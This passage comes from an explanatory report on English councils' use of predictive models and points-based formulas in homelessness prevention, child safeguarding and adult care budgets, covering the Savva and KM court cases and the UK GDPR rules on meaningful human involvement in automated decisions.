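| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 945 of the 1,000 children correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 950 correctly. Clayton and colleagues make a similar point about a popular measure, area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random at-risk case above a random case that isn't at risk. Ten of their models scored above 0.65 on it, mostly by recognising the many children who were not at risk. For their own threshold they used average precision, which combines precision across different cut-off points and isn't inflated in this way.

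The models were still better than guessing, since 25 children picked at random would include only one or two at risk. Guessing would give an average precision of about 0.05 in this example, so 0.65 was a demanding threshold. The researchers would have wanted a higher one before anyone used a model in practice.

Whether 40% precision is good enough depends on how the council responds to a flag. Making 15 unnecessary calls for every 10 useful ones may be acceptable if a flag leads to a friendly phone call, but if it leads to a child protection enquiry, 15 families come under suspicion without cause. In either case, low recall is dangerous if a social worker treats the absence of a flag as reassurance. The council could lower the cut-off to find more of the 40 missed children, but it would usually flag a larger share of families wrongly.

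Xantura's chief executive, Wajid Shafiq, replied that the study did not prove that machine learning can't work in children's social care. He is right, and newer language models can probably get more out of social workers' notes than the 2020 methods could. But better software would not remove every difficulty. Michael Sanders, one of the study's researchers, thought the notes were unreliable for prediction partly because staff and working methods change over time.

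Sanders also said that anyone who believed their models worked should publish the results. Few seem to have done so properly. In *Beware the algorithm*, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026) reviewed 37 studies of prediction in children's services and found that most gave little information on error rates and rarely examined the harm to families flagged by mistake.

### Help and scrutiny in Bristol

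*Data Scores as Governance* describes how Camden used combined records to detect fraud, while Hackney used them with Xantura to find families who needed extra support. Hackney dropped its system in late 2019 because it had not delivered the expected benefits. Researchers at the Data Justice Lab found 61 cancelled automated systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022).

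Bristol used the same scores for both purposes. The city council and Avon and Somerset Police launched the Think Family Database in 2016, and it now holds records on nearly half a million people. IICSA's *Predictive analytics*, from the national inquiry into child sexual abuse, counted 35 datasets about children from schools, housing, the police and elsewhere. The idea was to combine information that services held separately, such as a school's knowledge of a child's growing absences and the police's knowledge of violence at home.

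A police data scientist then used the database to build models that scored children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* that the sexual exploitation model learned from anonymised data on 1,000 children known to have suffered abuse. Persistent absence from school or concerns about mental health raised a child's score, and the model also used data on whom the child knew. According to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*, both models also used rent arrears and free school meals. A family's poverty could therefore raise a child's score.

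Social workers used the scores to decide which children to support first, while police used them to look for potential abusers. Safeguarding leads in schools could also see them. More people had access to the underlying database, whose 600 users by 2020 included housing officers, police safeguarding staff and the council's benefits team (Davies, 2020). A family support worker who sees rent arrears might offer help with a budget, while a benefits officer might wonder whether the family has reported all its income. Gary Davies, who led the project, recalled residents saying they accepted the use of their data to support them but not its use against them, a separation the database couldn't guarantee.

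Davies told Wilding and Burgess that the scores at first mostly pointed to children whom social workers already knew. The police wanted to score children across five council areas but could not agree data sharing with the other councils, so they stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on their own records. These cover crimes and victims but leave out most of what schools and housing officers know. The scores then got worse. Staff noticed that children they expected to see were missing from the results, and that some recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars.

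The Bristol Cable (2026) learned through a freedom of information request that staff eventually called the models "not fit for operational use" and that the council shut them down in May 2023. Social Finance, a non-profit organisation, reviewed the project that year and called the scores its weakest element, but found that the database itself could help staff respond sooner. Councils can let social workers read a family's combined records without scoring the family, and in Bristol only the combined records seem to have been of much use.

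The reviewers could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept a record of why they stopped using the models. Davies says that staff never relied on the scores, but one worker told the reviewers that they had methodically checked a list of 30 names until doing so took too much time. Debbie Watson, a University of Bristol professor who has studied the project, believes the scores seriously affected some young people. Without the records, no one can work out how many children the models missed or wrongly flagged. The council still uses a model to predict which young people will end up out of education, work and training.

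### Whether the calls prevent homelessness

A model can predict homelessness accurately even if the phone calls it prompts don't prevent any. The four-council project therefore uses a randomised trial to test whether the calls help, comparing people who got one with similar people who didn't. The research company Verian randomly splits each list of about 500 in half, and the council rings only one half. People in the other half can still ask the council for help in the usual way.

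The trial's results do not appear to be public yet. The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *Using data to prevent homelessness* said they were due in autumn 2025, and Arundel, who works there, later said they would come in 2026. Verian (2026) wrote in May that it had "evaluated" the project, but gave no findings. Arundel and Whelan, in *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention*, say the trial involved about 2,000 households but do not report how many became homeless.

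The published comparisons are weaker. In Barking and Dagenham, residents the council rang about council tax arrears were more likely to agree a payment plan than similar residents it didn't ring. A payment plan is good for the council's finances and may well help the resident, but it doesn't show that anyone kept their home. In Maidstone, households the council contacted were less likely to become homeless, and Xantura's *Reducing Homelessness in Maidstone Case Study* claims a 40% reduction. Neither council chose whom to contact at random. People who answer the phone and accept help may already be better placed to avoid eviction than people who don't, so the calls could look effective even if they did nothing.

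A promising result from Los Angeles has the same weakness. The California Policy Lab's *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* reports that people who enrolled in a pilot there were 71% less likely to use street outreach or interim housing, but the randomised trial will not finish until 2027.

The English trial could show whether the calls greatly reduce homelessness, but it may be too small to detect a modest reduction. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 households that get no call become homeless. If the calls cut homelessness by 40%, only 60 of the 1,000 households that are called would become homeless, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. A fall from 100 to 80 would still help 20 households, but it could easily be due to chance. The trial was due to last three months and the model predicts nine months ahead, so the evaluators need to follow households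 well after the calls end.

Even if the calls clearly work, the trial can't show whether the councils needed a predictive model. Every household in it comes from Xantura's list, so the trial doesn't test whether ringing everyone with two months of rent arrears would work as well. It can help check the model's precision by measuring how many households on the list become homeless without a call.

### People who never hear from the council

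If the model gives Jean a score of 4% and the list stops at 10%, the council makes no decision about her, so she has nothing to appeal against. The same would be true if a chat assistant had wrongly put her off claiming. She can still ask the council for help if her landlord tries to evict her, but by then she will have lost several months in which a call might have helped.

The privacy notice for the homelessness project says that residents have the right to see their data, correct it and object to its use, and that the project involves no automated decision-making. Jean would have to know about the project to use these rights, and a council has no reason to write to people it doesn't plan to phone. One Bristol worker asked the Social Finance reviewers whether the people they discussed even knew the council had their data.

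Even if Jean obtained her score, she would find it hard to dispute, because she couldn't tell from the number alone where the cut-off was or that her rent arrears were missing. Correcting the score might get her a phone call, which the council has no particular duty to make. In the trial she might not get one even with a high score, because the council rings only half the people on the list.

The council can find these mistakes much more easily. When someone applies for homelessness help, staff could check whether the model had flagged them months earlier. Over a year, these checks would let the council estimate the model's recall among people who ask for help. If Jean applied, staff would also find her 4% score, and an officer could ask about the rent she owed even if she had never heard of the score.

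## Formulas that estimate a care budget

After a social worker assesses Jean Ellis's needs, the council must work out the cost of meeting them. Many English councils have started with a resource allocation system, a formula that turns the answers on an assessment form into an indicative budget. Most of these systems are spreadsheets or tables of fixed rules, not machine learning. Duffy's *Simplify the RAS* traces the first published one to work with Wigan Council in 2003. Disabled people have since taken councils to court over these systems, so judges have already considered how far an official may rely on a figure produced by a formula.

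Jean and an officer use the indicative budget, a first estimate, to plan her care. The officer or a panel then sets her personal budget. Section 26 of the Care Act 2014 defines a personal budget as a statement of what it costs the council to meet a person's needs, and how much of that the person and the council must each pay. Think Local Act Personal's *Assessment* explains that councils don't have to use a formula, but their way of allocating money must be timely, transparent and sufficient.

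*Understanding resource allocation processes in social care for frail older people* (Stewart and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest count of the methods councils use to estimate care budgets, but its survey of English councils dates from 2012. Of the 138 councils that replied, 59% used a points system and 13% used FACE's commercial tool, which fits a statistical model to people's needs and costs. The other 28% used neither. In some of these councils, an officer estimated the hours of care and multiplied them by an hourly price.

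Evidence of current use is weaker. Cumberland's online staff manual, tri.x's *Setting an Indicative Budget*, was amended in November 2024 and still tells staff to calculate a "ball-park" figure straight after the assessment. tri.x's manual for Southampton tells staff there to calculate one before care planning starts. Neither instruction shows whether a points formula produces the figure.

### From answers to points to pounds

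Burke and Hancock, in *Indicative and agreed personal budgets for older people* (2022), reproduce the questionnaire that one English council used. For most tasks, the person can answer that they manage without help, that they have enough help from family or friends, or that they need support from elsewhere. They also state how often they need support. In January 2019, each point on the questionnaire was worth £147.11 a year.

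Suppose Jean's council uses a simpler version that gives her 3 points for each day or night on which she needs support with a task, and prices each point at £150.

| Task | Jean's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Washing | Needs support, 7 days a week | 21 |
| Using the toilet at night | Needs support, 7 nights a week | 21 |
| Preparing meals | Manages without help | 0 |
| Total | | 42 |

Her indicative budget is 42 × £150 = £6,300 a year, or about £121 a week.

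If the answer on washing changes to "enough help from family or friends", Jean loses 21 points and her budget halves to £3,150 a year, or about £61 a week. That may be fair if her daughter helps her wash every day, but the answer could also come from a wrong inference by an AI transcription tool. An officer who saw only the total could not tell which had happened.

Some councils also reduce the result to hold down spending. *Relaaaaaaax, just have (blind) faith in your RAS* (Series, 2012) describes a "cost abatement multiplier" that usually takes 5% to 20% off everyone's figure. A 10% cut would leave Jean with £109 a week instead of £121. Luke Clements, a specialist in care law, wrote that at this stage councils abandon any science "in favour of witchcraft". *Hi Ho, Hi Ho, off to the ICO we go* (Series, 2012) also describes formulas that gave anyone living with family less than half of what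 they would get living alone, regardless of how much the family could help. Other formulas gave no points for answers that could indicate a need the council had to meet.

### Past spending in the price of a point

Many councils have used their own past spending to set the price of a point. Cambridgeshire looked at 260 people already receiving money for their care and divided each person's payment among their needs. In the resulting table, 1 point was worth £455 a year and 55 points were worth £61,000. At a flat £455 a point, 55 points would have been worth only about £25,000, so points were worth much more at the top of the scale.

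This method carries old decisions into new budgets. Suppose a council has been paying £24 an hour for daily 20-minute washing visits, when most people need 30 minutes. The formula would set the weekly budget for each person's visits at the £56 the council has been spending, although meeting the need properly would cost £84. If officers keep to the formula and the council later updates it from the new budgets, the next set of prices will also be based on the short visits. Checking the formula against past payments would not reveal the problem, because its estimates would match them closely.

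Past spending may also differ between groups. If a council has spent £80 a week on older people and £120 on younger disabled adults with the same needs, separate formulas keep that gap. A single formula, fitted to equal numbers of people from each group, would give everyone about £100. Some councils believed that equality law required a single formula, while others allowed for differences in the cost of each group's care.

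A new formula only redistributes the money a council already has. *How 'transparent' are personal budgets?* (Series, 2011) cites a chart by In Control, the charity that pioneered these systems, showing some people's budgets rising and others falling sharply. These changes could correct an old unfairness, perhaps for older people who had always received small packages, but could also leave some people unable to pay for the care they need.

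### Savva and the right to reasons

Rafaela Savva had serious health problems, lived alone in a basement flat and could not go out without help. In July 2009 she scored 16 points on a questionnaire, which Kensington and Chelsea council's formula converted to £82.91 a week. A panel also considered a fuller assessment by her social worker and set her budget at £170.45. Her health then got worse, and in November she scored 22 points, worth £112.21, but the panel kept her budget at £170.45. The council later said it had not raised the budget because the July sum had been too generous. Its decision letter enclosed her assessment but did not explain how the panel had reached the sum.

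Savva could not appeal to a tribunal, so she applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. She argued that the formula measured her needs relative to other residents' needs, but that the council had a duty to meet hers in full. The High Court rejected this argument but quashed the decision because the council had given no reasons. Each side appealed on the point it had lost, and the Court of Appeal upheld both rulings in *Savva v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea* (2010).

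The formula was lawful because the panel had treated the figure it produced as a starting point and looked at the other evidence. The High Court judge understood the council's barrister to accept that there would have been a persuasive case against the formula if it had been the only basis for the decision.

The council objected that it could not afford to give written reasons to some 5,000 people. The Court of Appeal accepted that this would be a burden but held that fairness required it, because a person given only a figure cannot tell whether the council has calculated it properly. The reasons could be short, and for Savva a list of services, the time allowed for each and the hourly cost would have been enough. Her assessment came to 11 hours 15 minutes a week, so £170.45 works out at about £15.15 an hour, which she could have compared with what local carers charged. The council did not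 have to explain the formula in every letter if it published a clear account on its website. It could also offer to give reasons on request.

### KM and the check against actual need

KM, a 26-year-old man, was born without eyes and had several other disabilities. He lived with his mother, brother and sister. Cambridgeshire accepted that all his needs were critical. He scored 62 points, above the formula's maximum of 55, so the council took the top figure of £61,000 a year and added £6,000 using a second calculator for especially expensive care, such as a carer who stays awake at night. KM's solicitors rejected the £67,000, and an independent social worker then costed a package at £157,000. The council reran the second calculator, assuming 14 hours of specialist paid care a day, and offered £85,000. KM wanted £120,000.

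The main problems were an unrealistic assumption in the formula and the council's poor communication with the family. KM's mother had said that the family would provide no unpaid help. The council did not believe her, but it used that assumption anyway and did not tell her that it disagreed. With a realistic allowance for her help, the formula would have given about £46,000 and the second calculator would have added nothing. The council also did not say that it thought the social worker's figures were far too high, and it did not fully explain the £85,000 until five months after offering it.

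In *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012), the UK Supreme Court set out what a council should do after a formula produces a figure. The council must cost the services the person actually needs "in a reasonable degree of detail" and judge whether the figure is too high, too low or about right. Once it has accepted that needs are eligible, it must meet them. It may choose a cheaper service that meets a need, but it can't leave the need unmet because money is short. The court also thought judges should look closely at cash offers, since a failure to meet someone's needs is harder to see when they receive a single sum than when the council arranges the services itself.

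All seven justices nevertheless ruled against KM. Cambridgeshire should have shown him its own estimate of what his carers would cost. But it had explained its offer in evidence during the case, and its mistakes had probably made the offer too high, so a fresh decision might have left him worse off. Disability Rights UK's *Councils told to do their sums properly* (2012) welcomed the judgment because, on its reading, a formula could not be the sole factor in a decision.

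Both cases predate the Care Act, but their reasoning very probably still applies. Section 26 ties the personal budget to the cost of meeting the person's needs, and government guidance still calls the first figure "ball-park". Officials also have a wider duty to inquire into the facts. If an officer copied the formula's figure into Jean's personal budget without costing her care, the decision would be hard to defend legally.

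Staff instructions do not always make clear that this costing should come next. Procedures Online's *Setting an Indicative Budget (Transition to Adult Care and Support)* tells staff who think a young person's figure is too low to look for errors in the record, check that they followed the right process, and then speak to a manager. These checks could catch a wrong answer about a daughter's help, but they would not show that the formula allowed for 20-minute visits when the person needed 30 minutes.

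### How close the first figure comes

Lucy Series and Luke Clements used freedom of information requests to find out how 20 councils built and applied their systems. In *Putting the cart before the horse* (2013), they concluded that the results undermined claims that formulas were simpler, fairer and more transparent than a social worker's judgement. Thirteen of the councils used points, and three more had stopped using them over concerns about accuracy. According to Series (2013), the main finding was that the formulas failed to predict the budgets people received. Even where a council used one formula for everybody, some groups received much less than it indicated.

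Colin Slasberg, Peter Beresford and Peter Schofield measured the gap between indicative and final budgets in about 5,000 cases from three councils. They divided the larger of each person's two budgets by the smaller, and the average ratios were 2.45, 2.59 and 2.81, Community Care reported. A ratio of 2.45 could mean an indicative budget of £245 and a final one of £100, or the reverse. A few extreme cases can push up an average like this, but similar totals can also hide large individual differences. In Hartlepool, the average ratio was 3.84, although the indicative budgets totalled only 8% more than the final ones. The formula worked tolerably well for planning the council's overall spending but predicted individual residents' budgets badly.

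Burke and Hancock report more recent and somewhat better figures. They compared the indicative and final budgets of 2,257 people aged 65 or over in one council in 2019. The indicative budgets totalled 23% more than the final ones, an average difference of £3,849 a year. For about 45% of people, the two budgets were within 25% of each other. The results depended heavily on the type of care.

| Main service | Budgets within 25% of each other | Indicative budget at least 1.75 times the final one |
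|---|---|---|
| Long-term residential care | 72% | 7% |
| Direct payment | 37% | 25% |
| Home care | 35% | 32% |
| Short-term residential or nursing care | 20% | 57% |

Burke and Hancock suggest that a fixed price per point can't reflect the jumps in cost between different kinds of care. Their sample may not be typical even of that council, because most of its older service users had no indicative budget on record.

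A better model might bring estimates closer to final budgets. *Modelling the relationship between needs and costs* (Clifford, Saunders and Gibbon, 2013) found that FACE's statistical method came much closer than a simple points system. Slasberg and colleagues replied that two councils using FACE had done no better than ten others. The dispute seems unresolved. Both sides judged the estimates by how closely they matched what councils had decided to pay, which may not have been enough to meet people's needs.

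A large gap between the estimated and final budgets makes planning harder, but it also suggests that officers aren't simply accepting the formula's estimate. Slasberg and colleagues concluded that the final budget was an entirely separate decision, so social workers were doing much of the work twice. But the figures don't rule out automation bias. When the two budgets are close, the formula may have been accurate or the officer may have been reluctant to depart from it. An officer may also correct a bad estimate by too little.

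### Councils that kept the formula secret

The Court of Appeal expected councils to publish an account of their formulas, but Series had trouble obtaining them. Series first asked eight councils in 2011, and none fully explained how it turned assessments into sums of money, according to Community Care. Cornwall and Essex initially refused, and Lancashire at one point said it held no further information. All three later released their scoring systems. When Series asked 20 councils in a second round, only Croydon and Hackney refused.

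Croydon argued that residents who knew the scoring might exaggerate their needs, with serious consequences for its budget. It also insisted that the tool did not "allocate" anything. Series thought these arguments contradicted each other, since a tool that only gave a starting point could hardly endanger the whole care budget. A resident who knew that help at night was worth 21 points would have a reason to ask for it, but an assessor can question the answer, and the council still works out what the care will cost before agreeing to pay. Croydon then gave a different reason for withholding the formula, that it hoped to profit from it. Series complained to the ICO, and Croydon released the formula before the regulator could rule on whether commercial interests justified keeping it secret.

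Hackney could not release its formula because it didn't have it. FACE owned the calculation and had not shown it to the council. The company wanted to keep it from competitors, and argued that checking its accuracy would require results from many people, not a reading of the formula. That is true, but a resident could still use a published formula to find out whether it took money off for living with relatives or gave no points for a particular need. Hackney's staff did know some of the formula's limits. They told Series that the council had chosen not to apply a general reduction, and that they raised the figure when someone needed a more expensive, culturally specific service.

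### The case for an early figure

Series accepts that the older method, in which social workers and managers decided each care package case by case, was highly subjective and left plenty of room for discrimination. A formula gives two people with the same answers the same starting figure, but only if they live in the same council area. When the researcher Sheena Asthana ran one example client through the systems of 33 councils, the indicative budgets ranged from £41 to £410.

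An early figure can also give residents more say. If Jean knows she might have about £121 a week, she can work out whether to employ someone she likes to help with her morning wash instead of taking whatever visit the council offers. Think Local Act Personal argues that this puts people on an equal footing with professionals when they plan care, and In Control Scotland's *The case for upfront budgets* (2016) calls this information "uniquely empowering". Both arguments depend on the figure being roughly right. Someone who plans around £121 and then gets £61 has wasted their time and may reasonably feel misled.

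Some supporters of early budgets are therefore critical of the formulas. Duffy and Etherington argue in *A Fair Budget* that too many of the formulas are bureaucratic, obscure and without empirical foundation, and they want councils to test much simpler versions. Think Local Act Personal reports that some councils have begun to rely on a social worker's judgement for the first figure, which is easier to explain but brings back some of the old subjectivity. It also allows councils to give a range. For Jean, a range of 25% either side of the formula's figure would be roughly £91 to £151 a week. In the council Burke and Hancock studied, a 25% range would have missed the final budget for well over half of the people receiving home care.

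## When the law treats human involvement as meaningful

The courts allowed councils to use care budget formulas because officials looked at other evidence before they decided. Data protection law similarly considers what people contribute to a decision, and gives Jean Ellis specific rights to an explanation and a human review only if software makes an important decision about her without meaningful human involvement. An officer's involvement can be meaningful, and so remove those rights, even if the officer accepts exactly what the software proposed.

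### Articles 22A to 22D

The rules are in the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the main law on how organisations use information about people. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the regulation's Article 22 with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a decision as "significant" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and as solely automated if it is made without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether their claim contains an error. The Act doesn't define "decision" or "meaningful".

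Article 22B protects special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A council may not make a solely automated significant decision using any of this data unless

- the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, or
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest in using the data.

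Care assessments are full of health information, and many benefit claims contain some. Consent must be freely given, so it is as doubtful a basis for using this information as it is for recording assessments. Councils are more likely to argue that the law authorises the decision. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), interprets that condition broadly. A council doesn't need an Act that mentions automation. A general legal power may be enough if the council can show why automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to use it. The council must also meet one of 23 listed conditions on substantial public interest, such as preventing or detecting unlawful acts.

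The restriction covers even small amounts of special category data, and can cover inferences. The ICO counts an inference, correct or not, if the organisation intends to draw it or to treat someone differently because of it. Some benefit risk scores use postcode profiles with names such as "Ethnicity Central". These are a difficult case because a council could say it never meant to infer anyone's ethnicity.

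When a council makes a significant decision solely by automated means, Article 22C requires it to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Suppose this applies to a decision to cut Jean's housing benefit after her pension rises. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends an explanation specific to her case, including the factors that mattered and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. The council would need to tell her in the decision letter that the new pension figure came from DWP and how it changed her award; a link to a general privacy notice would not be enough. If the figure was wrong, she could send her pension statement and ask for an officer with the authority to change the award. The council would normally have to act within a month, or three months if her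 request was complex.

Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations that specify which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They can also specify which effects count as similarly significant and add detail to the safeguards. Parliament must approve the regulations, and ministers do not appear to have made any yet. They did make separate regulations, in force since 12 May 2026, that require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Those regulations do not define "meaningful". Courts will have to take the code into account, but Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* does not expect it to take effect until 2027.

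### Weaker protection or clearer law

The old Article 22 gave people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects. It allowed exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the new rules as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that they do not apply to decisions made before February 2026.

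Critics told the parliamentary committee examining the bill that it would remove this right for every decision that did not use special category data. They also objected to ministers being able to redefine the central terms. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, supported the change in its *Briefing on automated decision making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, praising the "clear safeguards" and arguing that most automated decisions are low-risk ones, such as faster logins. This argument has little bearing on housing benefit decisions. In its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of its own draft guidance, the ICO accepts that the law now lets organisations automate more decisions, but expects clearer rules to reduce harm.

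The critics are right that the law no longer starts from a ban, and that a person now has to use the safeguards instead. But the change is probably smaller for councils than for private companies, because councils act under statutory powers and could often have relied on the old exception for decisions authorised by law.

The new definition of "solely automated" may help residents. Parliament has put the word "meaningful" into the law itself, so a council can no longer defend a token check by pointing to the old wording. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, which describes the old law, states that a solely automated decision has "no human involvement". Read literally, that would have let one click by an officer take a decision outside the rules. The regulator had already rejected that reading by 2019. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and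 solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes its warning that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. But ministers could weaken the new definition by using Article 22D to declare that a weak form of checking is meaningful.

### The regulator's test

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed in May. The ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming", so the details below may change.

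The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what a person should do, and be able to do, for their involvement to be meaningful. They should

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome,
- have the ability to influence the outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to change it,
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and
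- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to review every decision in a meaningful way. If a council automatically recalculates 1,000 awards and officers check 50 of them, the other 950 have no meaningful human involvement. The review also has to come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system doesn't count, because the designer knows nothing about the individual case. Typing data into the software doesn't count either. The ICO advises organisations to record how the person took part.

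In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The decision depends heavily on the system's output, but the manager could have looked at the same records and decided against a warning.

According to Data Protection Report, the earlier guidance said reviewers needed to be confident that their employer would not penalise them for overriding the system. An officer with the authority to change an outcome still has a good reason not to if disagreeing with a score requires a half-page explanation and accepting it requires none.

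An officer who nearly always agrees with a tool may still be checking its output carefully. If the tool is right 97% of the time, a careful officer will agree with it about 97% of the time, which is close to the rate for an officer who approves everything. The council needs other evidence to tell the two officers apart, such as notes of what each one looked at.

Organisations can easily misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many were probably making solely automated decisions, and Keystone Law (2026) reports that employers did not realise this. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The recruitment findings are a reason to be cautious about these self-reported figures.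 There appears to be no similar investigation of councils.

### Four council cases

The safeguards apply only if there is a decision about a person, it is significant, and nobody is meaningfully involved in making it. The table shows how these conditions apply to four uses of software, following the ICO's draft.

| Case | Decision about the person? | Significant? | Meaningful human involvement? | Do the safeguards apply? |
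|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | Usually not | Uncertain | No | Probably not |
| AI-drafted assessment signed by a social worker | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually not |
| Risk band an officer cannot lower | Probably | Uncertain | No | Uncertain |
| Automatic benefit recalculation | Uncertain | Yes | No | Probably, but the draft points both ways |

#### A chat answer

Suppose Jean asks about help with her rent, and the assistant wrongly replies that Universal Credit has replaced housing benefit for everyone. No officer sees the answer before she does. But the ICO thinks a decision has to involve some evaluation or analysis of personal information, and the assistant has only stated a general rule. On that view, its answer isn't a decision about Jean.

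The case is harder to judge if Jean gives her age, pension and savings, and the assistant tells her she does not qualify. The ICO uses "decision" broadly, to include a conclusion that may influence what happens next. Jean's legal entitlement hasn't changed, because she can still apply. But if she believes the answer, she loses the same money as someone whose claim the council has refused, and the ICO lists access to benefits and housing among the things to consider. A court could decide this either way. If the assistant also stopped her from reaching the application form, it would very probably be making a significant decision.

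Richmond has social workers review conversations, but this wouldn't change the result for an answer the user has already received. Although a later correction could still be very useful to the person, it isn't human involvement in the original decision.

#### An AI-drafted assessment

Whether Jean qualifies for care is a significant decision. A social worker has met her, can correct the draft and takes responsibility for the record, so there will usually be meaningful human involvement. The software that wrote the draft may not have proposed a decision on her eligibility.

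The answer is less certain when the social worker only skims the draft, as some did in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study. If she remembers the visit and decides for herself that Jean needs help at night, she has still taken a real part in the decision. If the tool also suggested "not eligible" and she signed without considering it, her signature would probably not count as meaningful involvement. If she considers eligibility carefully, the law probably treats her involvement as meaningful even when the summary she relies on omits something important.

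The ICO's point about training could cause councils more difficulty. Few social workers can explain why a language model leaves out particular details. If the final guidance required a detailed understanding of the model's logic, many signed assessments could fail the test for meaningful human involvement. A more realistic reading is that social workers need to know what kinds of error the tool makes and how to look for them.

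#### A risk band that an officer cannot lower

Under some risk-based verification schemes, an officer could raise a claim's risk band, and so ask for more evidence, but could not lower it. The score evaluates personal data, so choosing the band is probably a decision under the ICO's draft. The officer's involvement is very weak because she cannot reduce the evidence required, even if she studies the file and concludes that the claim is simple. The score is also a form of profiling, which Article 22A requires the council to consider.

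It is less clear whether the band has a significant effect. It doesn't itself reduce anyone's benefit, and a claimant who has recent bank statements may only need to make an extra trip to the council office. But someone who is in hospital, or who has left home without their papers, could have their claim delayed or refused. The ICO accepts that the same type of decision can have a significant effect on some people and not on others. It advises organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they are confident they can tell the two groups apart. A council following that advice would tell claimants that a score had influenced the evidence it asked for, and let an officer ask for less.

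#### An automatic recalculation

When software changes a claimant's housing benefit and sends the letter without an officer looking at the case, the decision has a legal effect. This is true even if the change is only 50p a month, because the statutory test for a legal effect sets no minimum amount. The ICO's examples of legal effects include approving or refusing a benefit and calculating tax due, so council tax reduction seems to fit too.

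It can be hard to tell whether software has made a "decision". The ICO's view is that it has not if it only applies a rule a person has already set. Its example is a business that decides which payment cards to accept and uses a machine to reject the others. A council could argue that Parliament or local councillors made the decision when they set the benefit rules, and that the software only does the arithmetic.

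The same draft gives a contrasting example of a system that automatically works out whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. The ICO treats this as a solely automated decision, but describes the system as using profiling, which an ordinary benefit calculation does not use. Neither example quite covers a program that takes a claimant's income data from DWP, applies fixed rules and issues a new award.

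A recalculation is probably a decision, because the software uses Jean's own income to reach a result that changes her legal entitlement. It would be odd for the council to send her an award notice and claim it had decided nothing. The payment card example involves no such assessment of a customer's circumstances. Still, if the final guidance keeps the exclusion as it stands, many councils will reasonably conclude that the rules don't cover their most heavily automated work. That reading would also help explain why DWP apparently tolerates automatic recalculation even though, according to Wigan's policy, it forbids automated decisions using its data.

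### When an officer's involvement removes the safeguards

Suppose two councils use the same program to recommend whether hardship applicants should get a grant. The program recommends refusing Jean because it has the wrong figure for her savings. The first council sends the refusal automatically. At the second, an officer reads the file and considers the recommendation properly, but doesn't notice the wrong figure and agrees.

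Only the first council owes Jean the Article 22C safeguards, although the same error in the same program cost her the same grant at both councils. The first council must explain what influenced the decision and let her ask for a human review. Once an officer's involvement is meaningful, it makes no difference how much the program influenced the decision. If officers at the second council genuinely considered 1,000 recommendations and accepted 990 of them, none of those 990 people would have these safeguards.

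There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. An officer can notice things the software has missed, and the applicant has somebody to hold responsible. Councils use software in almost every decision, so a rule that covered any influence from a computer could require them to send special notices even when an officer had only used a spreadsheet. Residents also keep other rights when an officer decides, including the right to see their data, and courts sometimes require councils to give reasons, as they did in Rafaela Savva's case.

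The legal distinction between fully automated decisions and those with meaningful human involvement gives councils a reason to add an officer without asking whether the officer improves the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* describes a growing practice among councils of naming an officer to review an AI system's output, both to catch errors and to keep the system from counting as fully automated. LOTI, an innovation body for London's councils, worries that this will make tools seem safer than they are and lead councils to adopt riskier ones. The ICO has also observed that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support". That label may be accurate, but it takes those systems outside the safeguards for fully automated decisions.

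A law that linked the rights to how much the software influenced a decision would avoid some of this problem. For example, it could require councils to disclose any score that an officer saw before refusing help, even if the officer was free to ignore it. Councils would have to tell more people about more tools, but Jean would at least know that a score existed and could ask what information it used.

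### The duty to inquire

Public law may fill part of the gap. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (UK Constitutional Law Association, 2 December 2026), Samiul Huq argues that officials who rely on AI must take reasonable steps to find out whether it is suitable and reliable. This duty would apply even when an official is meaningfully involved, because it comes from the ordinary law on how public bodies make decisions.

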